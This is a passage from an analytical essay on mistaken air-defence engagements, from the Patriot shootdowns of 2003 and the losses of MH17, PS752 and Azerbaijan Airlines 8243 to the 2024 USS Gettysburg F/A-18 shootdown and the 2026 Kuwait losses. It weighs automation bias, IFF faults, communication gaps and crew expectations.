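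The claim is persuasive, but "lack of vigilance" poorly describes what went wrong. The Stark's crew failed to pay attention to a contact that turned out to be an attacker, whereas the Patriot crews noticed their tracks and reacted quickly. The Patriot crews needed a reason to doubt the system's output. Hawley himself warned against putting too much blame on them. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he says they did what they had been trained to do.

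His diagnosis explains how a Patriot crew could make such a mistake better than it explains why these particular crews did. As many as 40 American fire units served in the war with much the same software, training and culture, and most never shot at a friendly aircraft. The failed IFF, missing communications and radar interference help explain why the mistakes happened where they did.

Hawley had also been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992. The shootdowns vindicated him, and he might have been inclined to find what he expected. But a warning given eleven years earlier is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards. An officer who helped investigate the shootdowns told Hawley that his 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened".

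Better training might not be enough either. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising such a system. He doubted that people could stay alert for hours and then reliably step in at the right moment.

### A battery on its own

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot relied too much on automation. Crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board wanted operators to have more control.

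But the board also stressed two problems outside the battery, one of which was identification. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. It recommended repairing the system and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The other was information sharing. The board thought the forces were "a long way" from being able to routinely exchange tracks between Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft and work out which ones referred to the same object, though people tended to assume this already happened. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest contact, and in some cases even that link was weak.

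In the Tornado shootdown, the lack of a working IFF reply and a wider air picture probably mattered more than how much control the operators had. The Patriot crew could already hold fire, but they had little reason to do so without that information, and more control would not have provided it.

The F/A-18 shootdown shows that communication alone is not enough to prevent attacks on friendly aircraft. Two batteries and a command centre were in contact, and this made them more confident in the same mistake. They needed information from a source without the Patriot radars' faults, such as a radar aircraft tracking two Navy jets on their way home.

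### Was the Tornado a case of automation bias?

The students in Skitka's experiment on automation bias had accurate instruments, but many followed the computer aid instead. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less to check the computer against. They queried the IFF, but it returned the same misleading result that the computer had already used. They had no Mode 1 codes and no direct connection to battalion headquarters.

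The crew probably had other evidence. They could have considered the track's speed and height, and whether Iraq was likely to have an aircraft in position to launch an anti-radiation missile. A track descending towards a coalition air base could also have raised doubts. After the war the Army taught crews how to query the system about its labels, which suggests that useful information may have been available in 2003. But the Ministry of Defence does not say in its summary what the crew looked at besides the symbol and the IFF result, so it is impossible to tell whether they ignored evidence against the label.

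The crew could also have waited. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so even a short delay might have saved the aircraft. But if the missile had been real, waiting would have put the crew and their radar at risk. Whether waiting was worth the risk depended on how often the system mistook aircraft for missiles. The crew's training had focused on generic threats, and nobody seems to have prepared them for such mistakes.

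Automation bias may explain why the crew did not use more of the minute they had. But they had been taught to trust the system, and their only recorded check agreed with its label, so their belief in the label can be explained without automation bias. A sceptical crew would have had a better chance of saving the Tornado, but they would have had to doubt both the computer and the IFF result while apparently under attack.

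## Why do crews with less automation also fire at airliners?

The Patriot crews in Iraq had learned to trust a computer that labelled tracks for them. If that trust were the main cause of mistaken engagements, crews who identify contacts themselves should rarely fire at airliners. Four cases since 2014 test this: three airliners lost over or near Ukraine, Iran and Russia, and a burst of small-arms fire in Denmark. The missile launchers involved also track targets and guide missiles automatically, but in at least two of the cases a person seems to have decided what the target was.

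### Malaysia Airlines 17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people aboard died. The Dutch Safety Board's *MH17 Crash* identifies the weapon as a 9M38-series missile from a Buk, a Soviet-designed system carried on tracked vehicles. The Board used simulations to narrow the launch site to 320 square kilometres and left finding the exact spot to criminal investigators.

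In November 2022 a court in The Hague convicted three men of murder in their absence and acquitted a fourth. The judges found that the launcher came from Russia and fired from farmland near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible. The court thought that whoever fired had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, and it found no evidence of a proper effort to identify the target.

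A Buk battery normally has a search radar that looks in every direction and a command vehicle that sorts the tracks and assigns targets to the launchers. Each launcher also has its own radar, so it can find a target and fire without the other vehicles. But that radar covers only a sector of the sky, so a crew relying on it might not see that a contact is following the same route as a dozen earlier ones. The launcher's IFF also could not distinguish an airliner from a Ukrainian transport, because neither would answer it.

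The crew probably had some time. If the radar picked up an airliner at 80 kilometres and the missile had a range of 30, the airliner would take more than three minutes to come into range at 250 metres per second. A crew that used those minutes to watch the same radar would have learned little. It needed a flight schedule, a civil receiver or someone to call.

The crew also needed to know how many airliners were overhead. The Dutch Safety Board counted 160 over the area that day before the airspace closed. If two Ukrainian military aircraft also flew at similar heights, the odds were 80 to 1 against any one high-flying contact being military. A crew that thought airliners had stopped coming would have judged such a contact far more likely to be military than civilian.

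Outsiders do not know whether the crew believed this, what was on the launcher's screen, whether somebody elsewhere had reported a target, or whether the crew considered that it might be an airliner. No crew member has explained the shot in public, and in 2023 the international investigators said they lacked the evidence to prosecute any of them. The case shows that a launcher with a very limited view can destroy an airliner, but it gives no direct evidence of how the crew reasoned.

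### Ukraine International 752

Much more is public about the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, though most of it comes from Iran, whose forces shot the plane down. On 8 January 2020 Iran launched ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian forces expected a counter-strike, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*. A few hours later, one of their air-defence units fired two missiles at the Boeing 737, which had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

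Western officials and analysts identified the weapon as a Tor, a short-range Russian system that carries its radar and eight missiles on a single tracked vehicle, as Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet* reports. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization published a factual report in July 2020 and a final one in March 2021. It described a chain of errors:

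1. The unit had moved, and its crew failed to realign the radar with north. Every direction it measured was wrong by 107 degrees.
2. The operator detected the airliner and did not recognise it as a departing flight. He reported it to command as a threat.
3. Command did not answer, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020).
4. He fired anyway. Iranian procedure required him to wait for confirmation, as AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) notes.

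The airliner was flying north-west, on a heading of 309 degrees. World of Aviation reports that the unit saw a heading of 056 degrees, which is 309 plus the 107-degree error, minus 360. An aircraft climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be coming from the south-west. The error also rotated positions around the launcher, so an aircraft 10 kilometres away would appear about 16 kilometres from its true position. The operator therefore had no reason to connect this contact with the runway.

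But a misaligned radar still measures distance, speed and height correctly. The Revolutionary Guards' aerospace commander said afterwards that the operator had feared a cruise missile. If so, the airliner's height was evidence against that, because it was climbing and cruise missiles usually stay low. Iran's reports leave unclear whether the operator considered the height.

The commander said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to Iran's own reports, about 45 seconds passed between detection and the first launch, so the ten seconds can only refer to the end of that period. Even 45 seconds is little time to report a target, wait for an answer and try another channel.

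The missile operator's lack of an answer from the coordination centre mattered more than his lack of time, because the centre knew what the aircraft was. Iran had raised its alert level at about 4 a.m. and made the military responsible for approving departures, and the military cleared this flight at 06:10, two minutes before it took off, according to World of Aviation. Telling the operator what the aircraft was would have saved it.

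### The Canadian objections

Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, set up a forensic team to examine Iran's account. In *Command and Control Failures*, part of its 2021 report, the team called the misalignment claim "unsubstantiated and questionable". Iran said the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54 and then stayed on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner left. Missile experts told the team that if standby meant switching off the radar, the crew would have had less chance to notice the error, but Iran did not say what the crew did during standby.

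A unit on high alert, expecting an American attack at any minute, also has little reason to sit on standby for over an hour with its radar off. A crew would not normally expect to lose its bearings after driving 100 metres.

The team also asked why the people in charge of the unit had neither noticed the misalignment nor ordered the operator to hold fire. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* reports that the team could not tell whether the launcher belonged to a larger battery, where the coordination centre was, or what place the centre had in the chain of command.

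No independent investigator has verified the 107-degree error. If it happened, the operator was acting on false information from his equipment, much as the Patriot crews were. If it did not, he fired at an aircraft that his radar showed climbing away from an international airport, and his expectations and training would have to explain much more of his decision. Either way, he fired without the approval he needed, which was possible because the launcher would fire whether or not anyone had approved.

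### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, when something damaged it. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people aboard, 38 died.

Kazakhstan is leading the inquiry. Its preliminary report said two strikes came in quick succession at 05:13 GMT, as the aircraft was about to land, and described damage typical of missile strikes, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). In December 2025 the investigators said that "warhead elements" had presumably caused the damage but that they could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*.

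By March 2026 investigators had received all the expert assessments, and a deputy prime minister promised conclusions in the coming months, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026). On 1 May the transport ministry said the inquiry was still open, according to *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026) by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

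Russia has admitted more than the inquiry has found. President Putin first apologised only for the fact that the incident happened in Russian airspace. In October 2025 he told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that two Russian air-defence missiles, fired at Ukrainian drones, had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. In April 2026 the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation. *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026), published by the Uzbek news site Вести.UZ, gives the cause as the accidental "срабатывание" of an air-defence system. That word can describe a device going off or a system engaging a target, so it leaves open whether anyone decided to fire.

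Azerbaijani officials have also blamed electronic jamming and a Pantsir, a Russian short-range system. The interim report did not establish either. If a Pantsir was responsible, the case may not belong with the less automated ones, since that system can fire automatically. Until investigators publish the launcher's mode and what its crew saw, the loss of Flight 8243 is evidence of the danger of flying near an air-defence battle, but it can't be used to judge automation.

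### The shots at Borris

In the Danish case, on the evening of 28 September 2025, troops guarding Ukrainian trainees at the Borris camp in western Jutland fired 43 shots at what they took to be drones. They used guns, with no missiles or combat direction system, and nobody was hurt.

The soldiers at Borris had good reason to expect drones. Less than a week earlier, reports of unknown drones had disrupted Copenhagen airport. According to *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026), soldiers at Borris reported a drone 30 metres up, shining a light on a building, in the night before 24 September, and the next night other soldiers fired nine shots at several more drones.

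The military's first public account put the shooting at 20:20, about ten minutes after a Widerøe Dash 8 airliner had flown over on its way to Billund. Local people disputed this, and the Danish broadcaster TV 2 found that a resident had sent a text message at 20:09 that read "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) summarises TV 2's investigation and cites flight-tracking data that put the airliner over the camp between 20:06 and 20:07.

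On 1 October 2026 the army's chief, Major General Peter Boysen, admitted that the soldiers had fired between 20:06 and 20:08. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) reports that the army had reached this estimate before the first account appeared, and that the revised report does not explain why the army had changed the time to 20:20.

The military maintains that nobody fired at the airliner. The soldiers say they are certain they fired at drones, in a completely different direction. By the army's figures, their ammunition could climb to about 1,900 metres at most, and the airliner came no closer than about 2,700 metres. Boysen thinks the targets were probably drones. In a statement quoted in Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*, the military said only that it could not rule out an overlap in time.

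The range figures show that the airliner was safe, but not what the soldiers were aiming at, because a soldier who mistakes an airliner for a low drone will also misjudge its distance. The direction of fire would settle that question, but the published evidence for it is the soldiers' own account.

Such a mistake is easy to make in the dark, because an observer has to guess the distance and is likely to choose one that fits what he expects. An airliner flying at 150 metres per second, 2,700 metres away, crosses the sky at the same rate as a drone flying at 11 metres per second, 200 metres away. The lights on the Dash 8's wingtips, about 28 metres apart, would look like lights two metres apart on the drone.

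The overlap makes it more likely that the soldiers mistook an airliner for a drone, but how much more likely depends on the traffic. Suppose an airliner passes every 20 minutes and stays overhead for one minute. Two minutes of shooting at a real drone would then overlap with an airliner's pass about 15% of the time, whereas shooting at an airliner always would. The overlap would therefore multiply the odds of a mistake by nearly seven. Even so, if drones really were over the camp that evening, as the army believes, the soldiers could still have been shooting at one.

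Expectation also shaped the records. Forsvaret's *Resume af evaluering af droneindsats* (2026) states that the armed forces received almost 200 reports of objects in the air over their sites between 22 September and 6 October. It adds that the reports varied in quality and that very probably not all of the objects were drones. Staff at first labelled all such reports "drone incidents", even when nobody had confirmed a drone, according to Європейська правда's *ЗМІ* (2026), which cites documents obtained by another broadcaster, DR. A soldier who heard the number of drone incidents would expect another, and his own report would add to the count.

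### Time, expectation and data

| | Malaysia Airlines 17 | Ukraine International 752 | Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Borris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Unknown, possibly minutes | About 45 seconds, by Iran's account | Unknown | Unknown; the firing lasted at most two minutes |
| Expected threat | Probably Ukrainian military aircraft | American attack | Ukrainian drones, by Russia's account | Drones |
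| Communication | Unknown | Command did not answer | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data | Probably one launcher's radar | Directions wrong by 107 degrees, by Iran's account | Unknown | Apparently eyesight |
| Airspace | Open at the airliner's height | Open, with military clearance for each flight | Open to the flight; timing of closure disputed | Open |

In every case, the people who fired were expecting an attack, as the crew of USS Vincennes was before it shot down Iran Air 655. Time pressure was a less consistent factor, since at Borris no missile was seconds away from killing anyone.

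So automation is not a necessary cause of these errors. Bode and Watts include the first two losses in their argument that human control has become nominal, but someone who fires without waiting for permission has, if anything, too much control. But the cases cannot show that automation is harmless, because somebody fired in all of them. To find out whether crews with more automation make more or fewer mistakes, researchers would need to know how many airliners each kind of crew tracked without firing, which armed forces do not publish.

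### Closing the airspace

In all four cases, an airliner was flying close to people who were ready to shoot. Before 17 July 2014, Ukraine had closed its eastern airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and the Malaysian airliner was at 33,000. According to FlightGlobal, the Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine already had "sufficient reason" to close the airspace completely, and that none of the parties had recognised the danger to airliners. Airlines also kept flying there, with 61 operators from 32 countries using the airspace in the four days up to 17 July.

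Closing airspace sends airliners on longer routes, costs the state its overflight fees, and may amount to admitting that it has lost control of its territory. But even a small risk can justify it. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of losing an aircraft with 298 people aboard, closing the airspace would save about 0.3 lives a day. At 10 million dollars a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, that is worth nearly 19,000 dollars for each of the 160 flights. The detour would probably have cost less, but nobody made such an estimate in time.

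Iran compromised by keeping the airport open and having the military clear each departure. This works only if every launcher crew is told of each clearance. Otherwise, the state is sending airliners past frightened crews when only headquarters knows the flights have been cleared.

Closing the airspace late does not help much either. Aliyev has said that Russia closed the sky around Grozny only after the Azerbaijani airliner had been hit. An airliner at the centre of a zone with a 100-kilometre radius needs almost seven minutes to leave, and until then crews have to assume that civil aircraft are still there. Closure also makes crews more willing to fire at whatever remains, which puts any pilot who strays into the zone in more danger.

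### What a better system could have supplied

A combat direction system could have supplied the missing data in at least two of the cases. Airliners broadcast their identity, position and height, and cheap receivers can pick up these signals. The public could follow the Malaysian airliner on a website. A launcher crew with the same information on its screen would have had reason to doubt that its target was military. Software on the Iranian launcher could have compared the radar's picture with the broadcast positions, which would have revealed an error of 107 degrees as soon as the radar detected its first airliner.

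The system could also have delivered the clearance for Flight 752 straight to the launcher, so that the operator did not depend on someone answering him. Designers could go further and block the shot until headquarters approves, but then a unit that lost its communications during a real attack could not fire.

It is harder to give crews more time. A wider view of the airspace gives earlier warning, but the Tor's operator needed an answer more than a longer look at a misleading track. At Borris, a soldier with a flight-tracking application could have learned that an airliner was overhead, but not whether a drone was there too.

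No display can remove a crew's expectations, and an attacker can abuse position broadcasts by transmitting a false identity. These broadcasts may also fail where crews most need them. An airliner usually gets its position from satellite navigation, so jamming meant for drones, such as Azerbaijani officials allege took place near Grozny, can leave the airliner broadcasting a wrong position or none.

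## Why were friendly jets shot down over the Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026?

The crew of USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, had far more information than the people who shot down airliners over Ukraine and Iran, who may have had little beyond one launcher's radar. In December 2024 the ship ran air and missile defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute, notes that every unit involved had Link 16 and Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF. Yet Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to land on it. It destroyed one, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other.

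The Navy released its investigation a year later. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the causes included too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up or stepping in when a colleague is making a mistake. Many passages in the 152-page document are blacked out.

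### The weeks before

Gettysburg and Truman had little practice working together. A shortage of refuelling ships cut their planned ten-day group exercise at sea to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the group had simply worked down a list, with no chance to find out what failed and try something else. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that, once deployed, the two ships spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

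Press accounts disagree about when the ships arrived, but the cruiser Gettysburg had been back with the carrier group for three or four days when it fired. Air Force Times dates the cruiser's arrival to 18 December, four days after the carrier's, though the same article elsewhere puts the carrier's arrival ten days before the shootdown, which contradicts those dates. The carrier probably entered the Red Sea on 14 or 15 December, as Fortune (2024) reports that US Central Command acknowledged on 15 December that it had entered the Middle East.

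The ship's equipment was also unreliable. Investigators found that Link 16 had "noticeably degraded" in the preceding weeks, with numerous outages. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several intermittent failures of the IFF system. The display sometimes showed out-of-date replies or no Mode 5 replies at all. The system also sometimes failed to match replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that ships and aircraft use to pool their radar measurements.

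An intermittent fault can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because a crew will stop relying on a system that is plainly broken but keep trusting one that usually works, and may not notice when it next fails. Several of Gettysburg's sailors told investigators that IFF problems were frequent, but the watch on duty that night didn't know the system was failing. People on the ship hadn't properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and the strike group had done little about those it knew of.

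### The evening of 21 December

Times are in GMT, as for Vincennes. At about 17:00, Truman launched aircraft for strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg was responsible for defending the group against air attack but had taken no part in planning the strikes. The air wing had prepared a briefing on air defence, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and some units never received it. According to the investigation, members of the cruiser's CIC team did not understand the timing of the strike, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

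This made procedural identification much less useful, because an observer can recognise a pilot flying home as friendly this way only if they know the agreed route and time.

Link 16 went down at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00. Meanwhile, the Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the US carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of other drones. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* says the strike group's ships and aircraft defended it for several hours.

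Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to help with the defence. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. So he knew the original plan no longer described which aircraft were in the air or what they were doing.

As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's combat information centre was changing shifts at about the same time. Its helicopter was also landing, and the ship had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before it fired. A carrier-based E-2D Hawkeye surveillance plane was overhead, but its radar had a fault.

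| Source of evidence | How it could have helped | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A valid Mode 5 reply is strong evidence of a friend | Intermittent faults, unknown to the watch |
| Link 16 | Friendly aircraft report their own positions | Repeated outages, including about three hours that evening |
| The ship's radar | An unbroken track shows where an aircraft has come from | Coverage reduced for the helicopter landing |
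| The Hawkeye's radar | It gives a second view, from above | A fault in the radar |
| The air plan | It says which routes and times to expect | The CIC team did not understand it |
| The count of returning jets | It shows who is still flying | The crew thought everyone had landed |

A crew that has lost some of this evidence should become more cautious, because more of the contacts it can't identify will be friends. But it can do this only if it knows what it has lost, and the investigation described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

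### From "unknown" to cruise missile

The two jets appeared on Gettysburg's displays as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The CIC team then decided that they were anti-ship cruise missiles. The published accounts don't explain who made that decision, what evidence it was based on, or whether a computer rule played a part.

The crew's two false beliefs, that IFF was working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, would have reinforced each other. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft in the air for every missile, and a missile never replies to an IFF query. If the equipment works, perhaps one friendly aircraft in fifty also fails to reply, so the lack of a reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 50, from 1 to 10 up to 5 to 1. If the equipment is faulty and loses half of all friendly replies, the lack of a reply only doubles the odds, to 1 to 5.

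Now suppose that a crew thinks most of its aircraft have landed, so that it starts with even odds between a missile and a friend. These are its chances, after an unanswered query, of facing a missile:

| | Crew knows IFF is faulty | Crew thinks IFF works |
|---|---|---|
| Crew knows ten friends are up for every missile | 17% | 83% |
| Crew thinks a missile and a friend are equally likely | 67% | 98% |

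The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a crew could become almost certain of something false without misreading its screens. In the earlier example of a ship with time for one more check, waiting was best when the chance of an attack was between about 1% and 31%. Only the crew that is right about both its IFF and its aircraft arrives at an estimate in that range.

Speed should have given Gettysburg's crew some reason for doubt, because a jet returning to a carrier usually slows to less than half the speed of a Houthi cruise missile before it lands. But the available accounts do not include the speeds and heights that the ship's systems recorded or the ones that the crew noticed, so the two cannot be compared in the way that investigators compared the tapes with the testimony after the loss of Iran Air 655.

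Mislabelling the jets as missiles would also have made the crew think they had less time than they did. A jet at 250 knots takes well over three minutes to cover the distance that a sea-skimming missile covers in 86 seconds. The jets also weren't going to hit the ship, so the crew had no real deadline. Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

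Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also blamed the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Nearly the reverse happened on Vincennes, where the officers believed a shouted report over correct radar data. On Gettysburg, the equipment was failing to recognise friendly aircraft, and the crew assumed that aircraft without a friendly identification were not friendly. Telling crews to trust their systems more, or less, would help in one of these cases and hurt in the other, whereas a current list of broken equipment would have addressed the problem on Gettysburg.

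### Two missiles and a third target

Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at 23:25 and 23:26 on 21 December. It was already the 22nd in the Red Sea, which is the date the Navy uses. (The War Zone puts the shooting shortly before 2 a.m. local time, which doesn't quite match the time on either shore.)

The lost jet was coming back to land on Truman, although Central Command first said that it had just taken off. The Washington Times (2025) describes it as one of a wave of jets returning from the attack on Yemen, but the Navy's Atlantic air command told The War Zone that it had been on a refuelling mission. The Navy's account is more likely, since the jet had given fuel to the other jet shortly before.

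The pilot and weapons officer of the first jet saw the missile leave the cruiser Gettysburg. They had been looking for an attack drone and assumed that the ship was shooting at it. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected, and the pilot heard the missile explode just after his parachute opened.

The second crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile launch and turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners to outrun it and asked his weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. They saw its rocket motor burn out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet, which is consistent with this, since a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long. The jet shook as the missile went by, and the crew later landed on the carrier. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies credits their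 manoeuvres with defeating the missile, which is plausible, though the burnt-out motor may have helped.

Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the jet that was lost.

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed that a contact previously identified as a cruise missile now had "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a suspected attack on friendly forces, but commanders realised what was happening too late to prevent the loss. The battle watch captain, the staff officer then supervising the group's operations, gave no order to break off the engagements or cease fire for almost five minutes.

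A cease-fire order had to come within about a minute to prevent the second launch. A later order could still have protected the third aircraft and anyone else in the air. The War Zone reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so even a prompt order might not have stopped the firing.

A general cease-fire during a missile attack could leave a carrier with thousands of people aboard undefended, which is a reason to hesitate before ordering one. But the battle watch captain could have stopped only the engagements of these contacts and left the ships free to fire at others. Since the screen showed a friendly symbol and a pilot was on the radio, that would have been worth doing even if he still thought the contacts were more likely to be missiles than jets.

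### The verdict on the captain

Investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his combat information center team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had already relieved him of command in January 2025.

The verdict is much harsher than the one on Will Rogers of the Vincennes, partly because the Navy judged the two captains by different standards. Admiral Crowe asked whether Rogers had acted prudently given what he believed. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision to shoot against the "totality of information available" to the captain. Crowe might have judged Hodges quite favourably, because a captain who sincerely believes that two cruise missiles are about to hit the carrier should fire at them. Rogers would have been much harder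 to defend under the later standard, because the airliner's correct height was on the console in front of his adviser.

The stricter test is better for finding out what went wrong, since applying it means examining why the captain's beliefs were false. It is less clearly a fair way to blame one man. The information "available" to him included faults that people had failed to report. Investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited what he could do, but held that he had been able to understand and reduce both the equipment problems and his watch's lack of proficiency. This is more convincing about the equipment, because Hodges could have insisted on hearing about every IFF failure but couldn't have added eight days to a group exercise.

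Others shared the blame. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged a more questioning attitude. Investigators also thought physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the CIC team to understand what was happening, and Business Insider mentions fatigue as one possible factor.

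The Navy hasn't said who else it disciplined. A senior official told reporters that he felt no obligation to publish the results. Kirk Lippold, who commanded USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to see the investigations to understand the causes and learn who was held accountable. He has a point, especially about the causes, because other navies also use Aegis and crews can't learn to recognise a pattern of failure if the findings are redacted.

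### A fault in other ships too

At a press briefing when the investigation was released, a Navy officer said that the IFF problem involved interoperability, meaning how well systems exchange and combine information. The officer said it was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Navy had found several faults in the Aegis software that created risks for their crews.

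The Navy says it has spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Saving one jet would cover that, since the Navy valued another Super Hornet that Truman lost in May 2025 at $60 million. Its surface warfare training organisation has also started 15 initiatives. But the officer said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software problems, which suggests that it hadn't finished. Another official told reporters he could not be fully confident that the Navy had dealt with everything that could go wrong.

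The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar faults it describes, or with the investigators' reference to the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 position reports. The claim may be true in the narrow sense that the faults were in software.

If many ships had the fault, it can't fully explain why Gettysburg fired at friendly jets. Other crews presumably saw friendly jets appear as "unknown" and worked out what they were. Gettysburg's crew had the same problem, but they knew less about the air plan, had practised less with the air wing, and had a new watch and a mistaken count of the aircraft still flying. A fleetwide fault would also mean that other ships were relying on people to catch the error each time, and the Navy hasn't published how often they had to.

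There had been at least one other close call in the Red Sea. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but a technical malfunction kept its missiles from reaching the drone, according to Business Insider.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E strike fighters were lost over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. Unnamed sources later told reporters that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, but some commentators still attribute the losses to operators on the ground. No official finding on the cause appears to be public, so it is too early to choose between these accounts.

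The accounts may not conflict. Although "air defences" usually suggests missile batteries, the term also includes fighters, so Central Command's wording could cover either.

The explanation depends on whether a missile battery or a fighter pilot fired. A pilot may have the same kinds of data as a missile crew, but he can also be close enough to see his target, and he may be acting on instructions from a controller on the ground. If a battery fired, investigators would want to know how its system labelled the three jets and whether it was in an automatic mode. If a pilot fired, they would look at what he could see, what his controller told him and whether his orders required him to identify a target by eye. Until someone establishes which of them fired, the case is not evidence that automation makes mistaken engagements more or less likely.

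The loss of three jets over Kuwait on one day suggests a common cause, since three unrelated misidentifications would be an unlikely coincidence. If the jets were flying together, one wrong identification could have been applied to all of them. A missing flight plan or mismatched codes could also have affected all three. The losses therefore shouldn't be counted as three separate mistakes when estimating how often such errors happen.

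The Kuwait and Gettysburg cases can be compared only to a limited extent. In both, a real attack was under way, so whoever fired had good reason to expect enemies in the sky. Friendly jets were flying in the same airspace, as they were when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and somebody on the friendly side knew the jets were friendly. On Gettysburg, that information didn't reach the captain because equipment was faulty, his crew didn't understand the air plan, and colleagues didn't speak up in time.

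In Kuwait, information identifying the jets as friendly had to pass from American to Kuwaiti forces. A published inquiry would first need to establish whether it did, and whether the shooter received it but disbelieved it, because the remedies would be quite different. If the Americans never passed on the jets' identities, or the Kuwaitis had no equipment that could receive them, the two forces need better links and shared codes. If the identities arrived and someone fired anyway, more data might not have saved the aircraft.

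## How does the military literature explain these errors?

If a government ever publishes an inquiry into the losses over Kuwait, it will probably start with whoever fired, since most inquiries start with the operator. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the crew, and investigators only later concluded that the ship's touch-screen steering had made such mistakes more likely.

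Researchers have proposed several other explanations for mistaken engagements. These differ mainly in when the proposed cause occurred, from the last few minutes in the combat information centre (CIC) to choices that engineers made decades earlier.

### Error under stress

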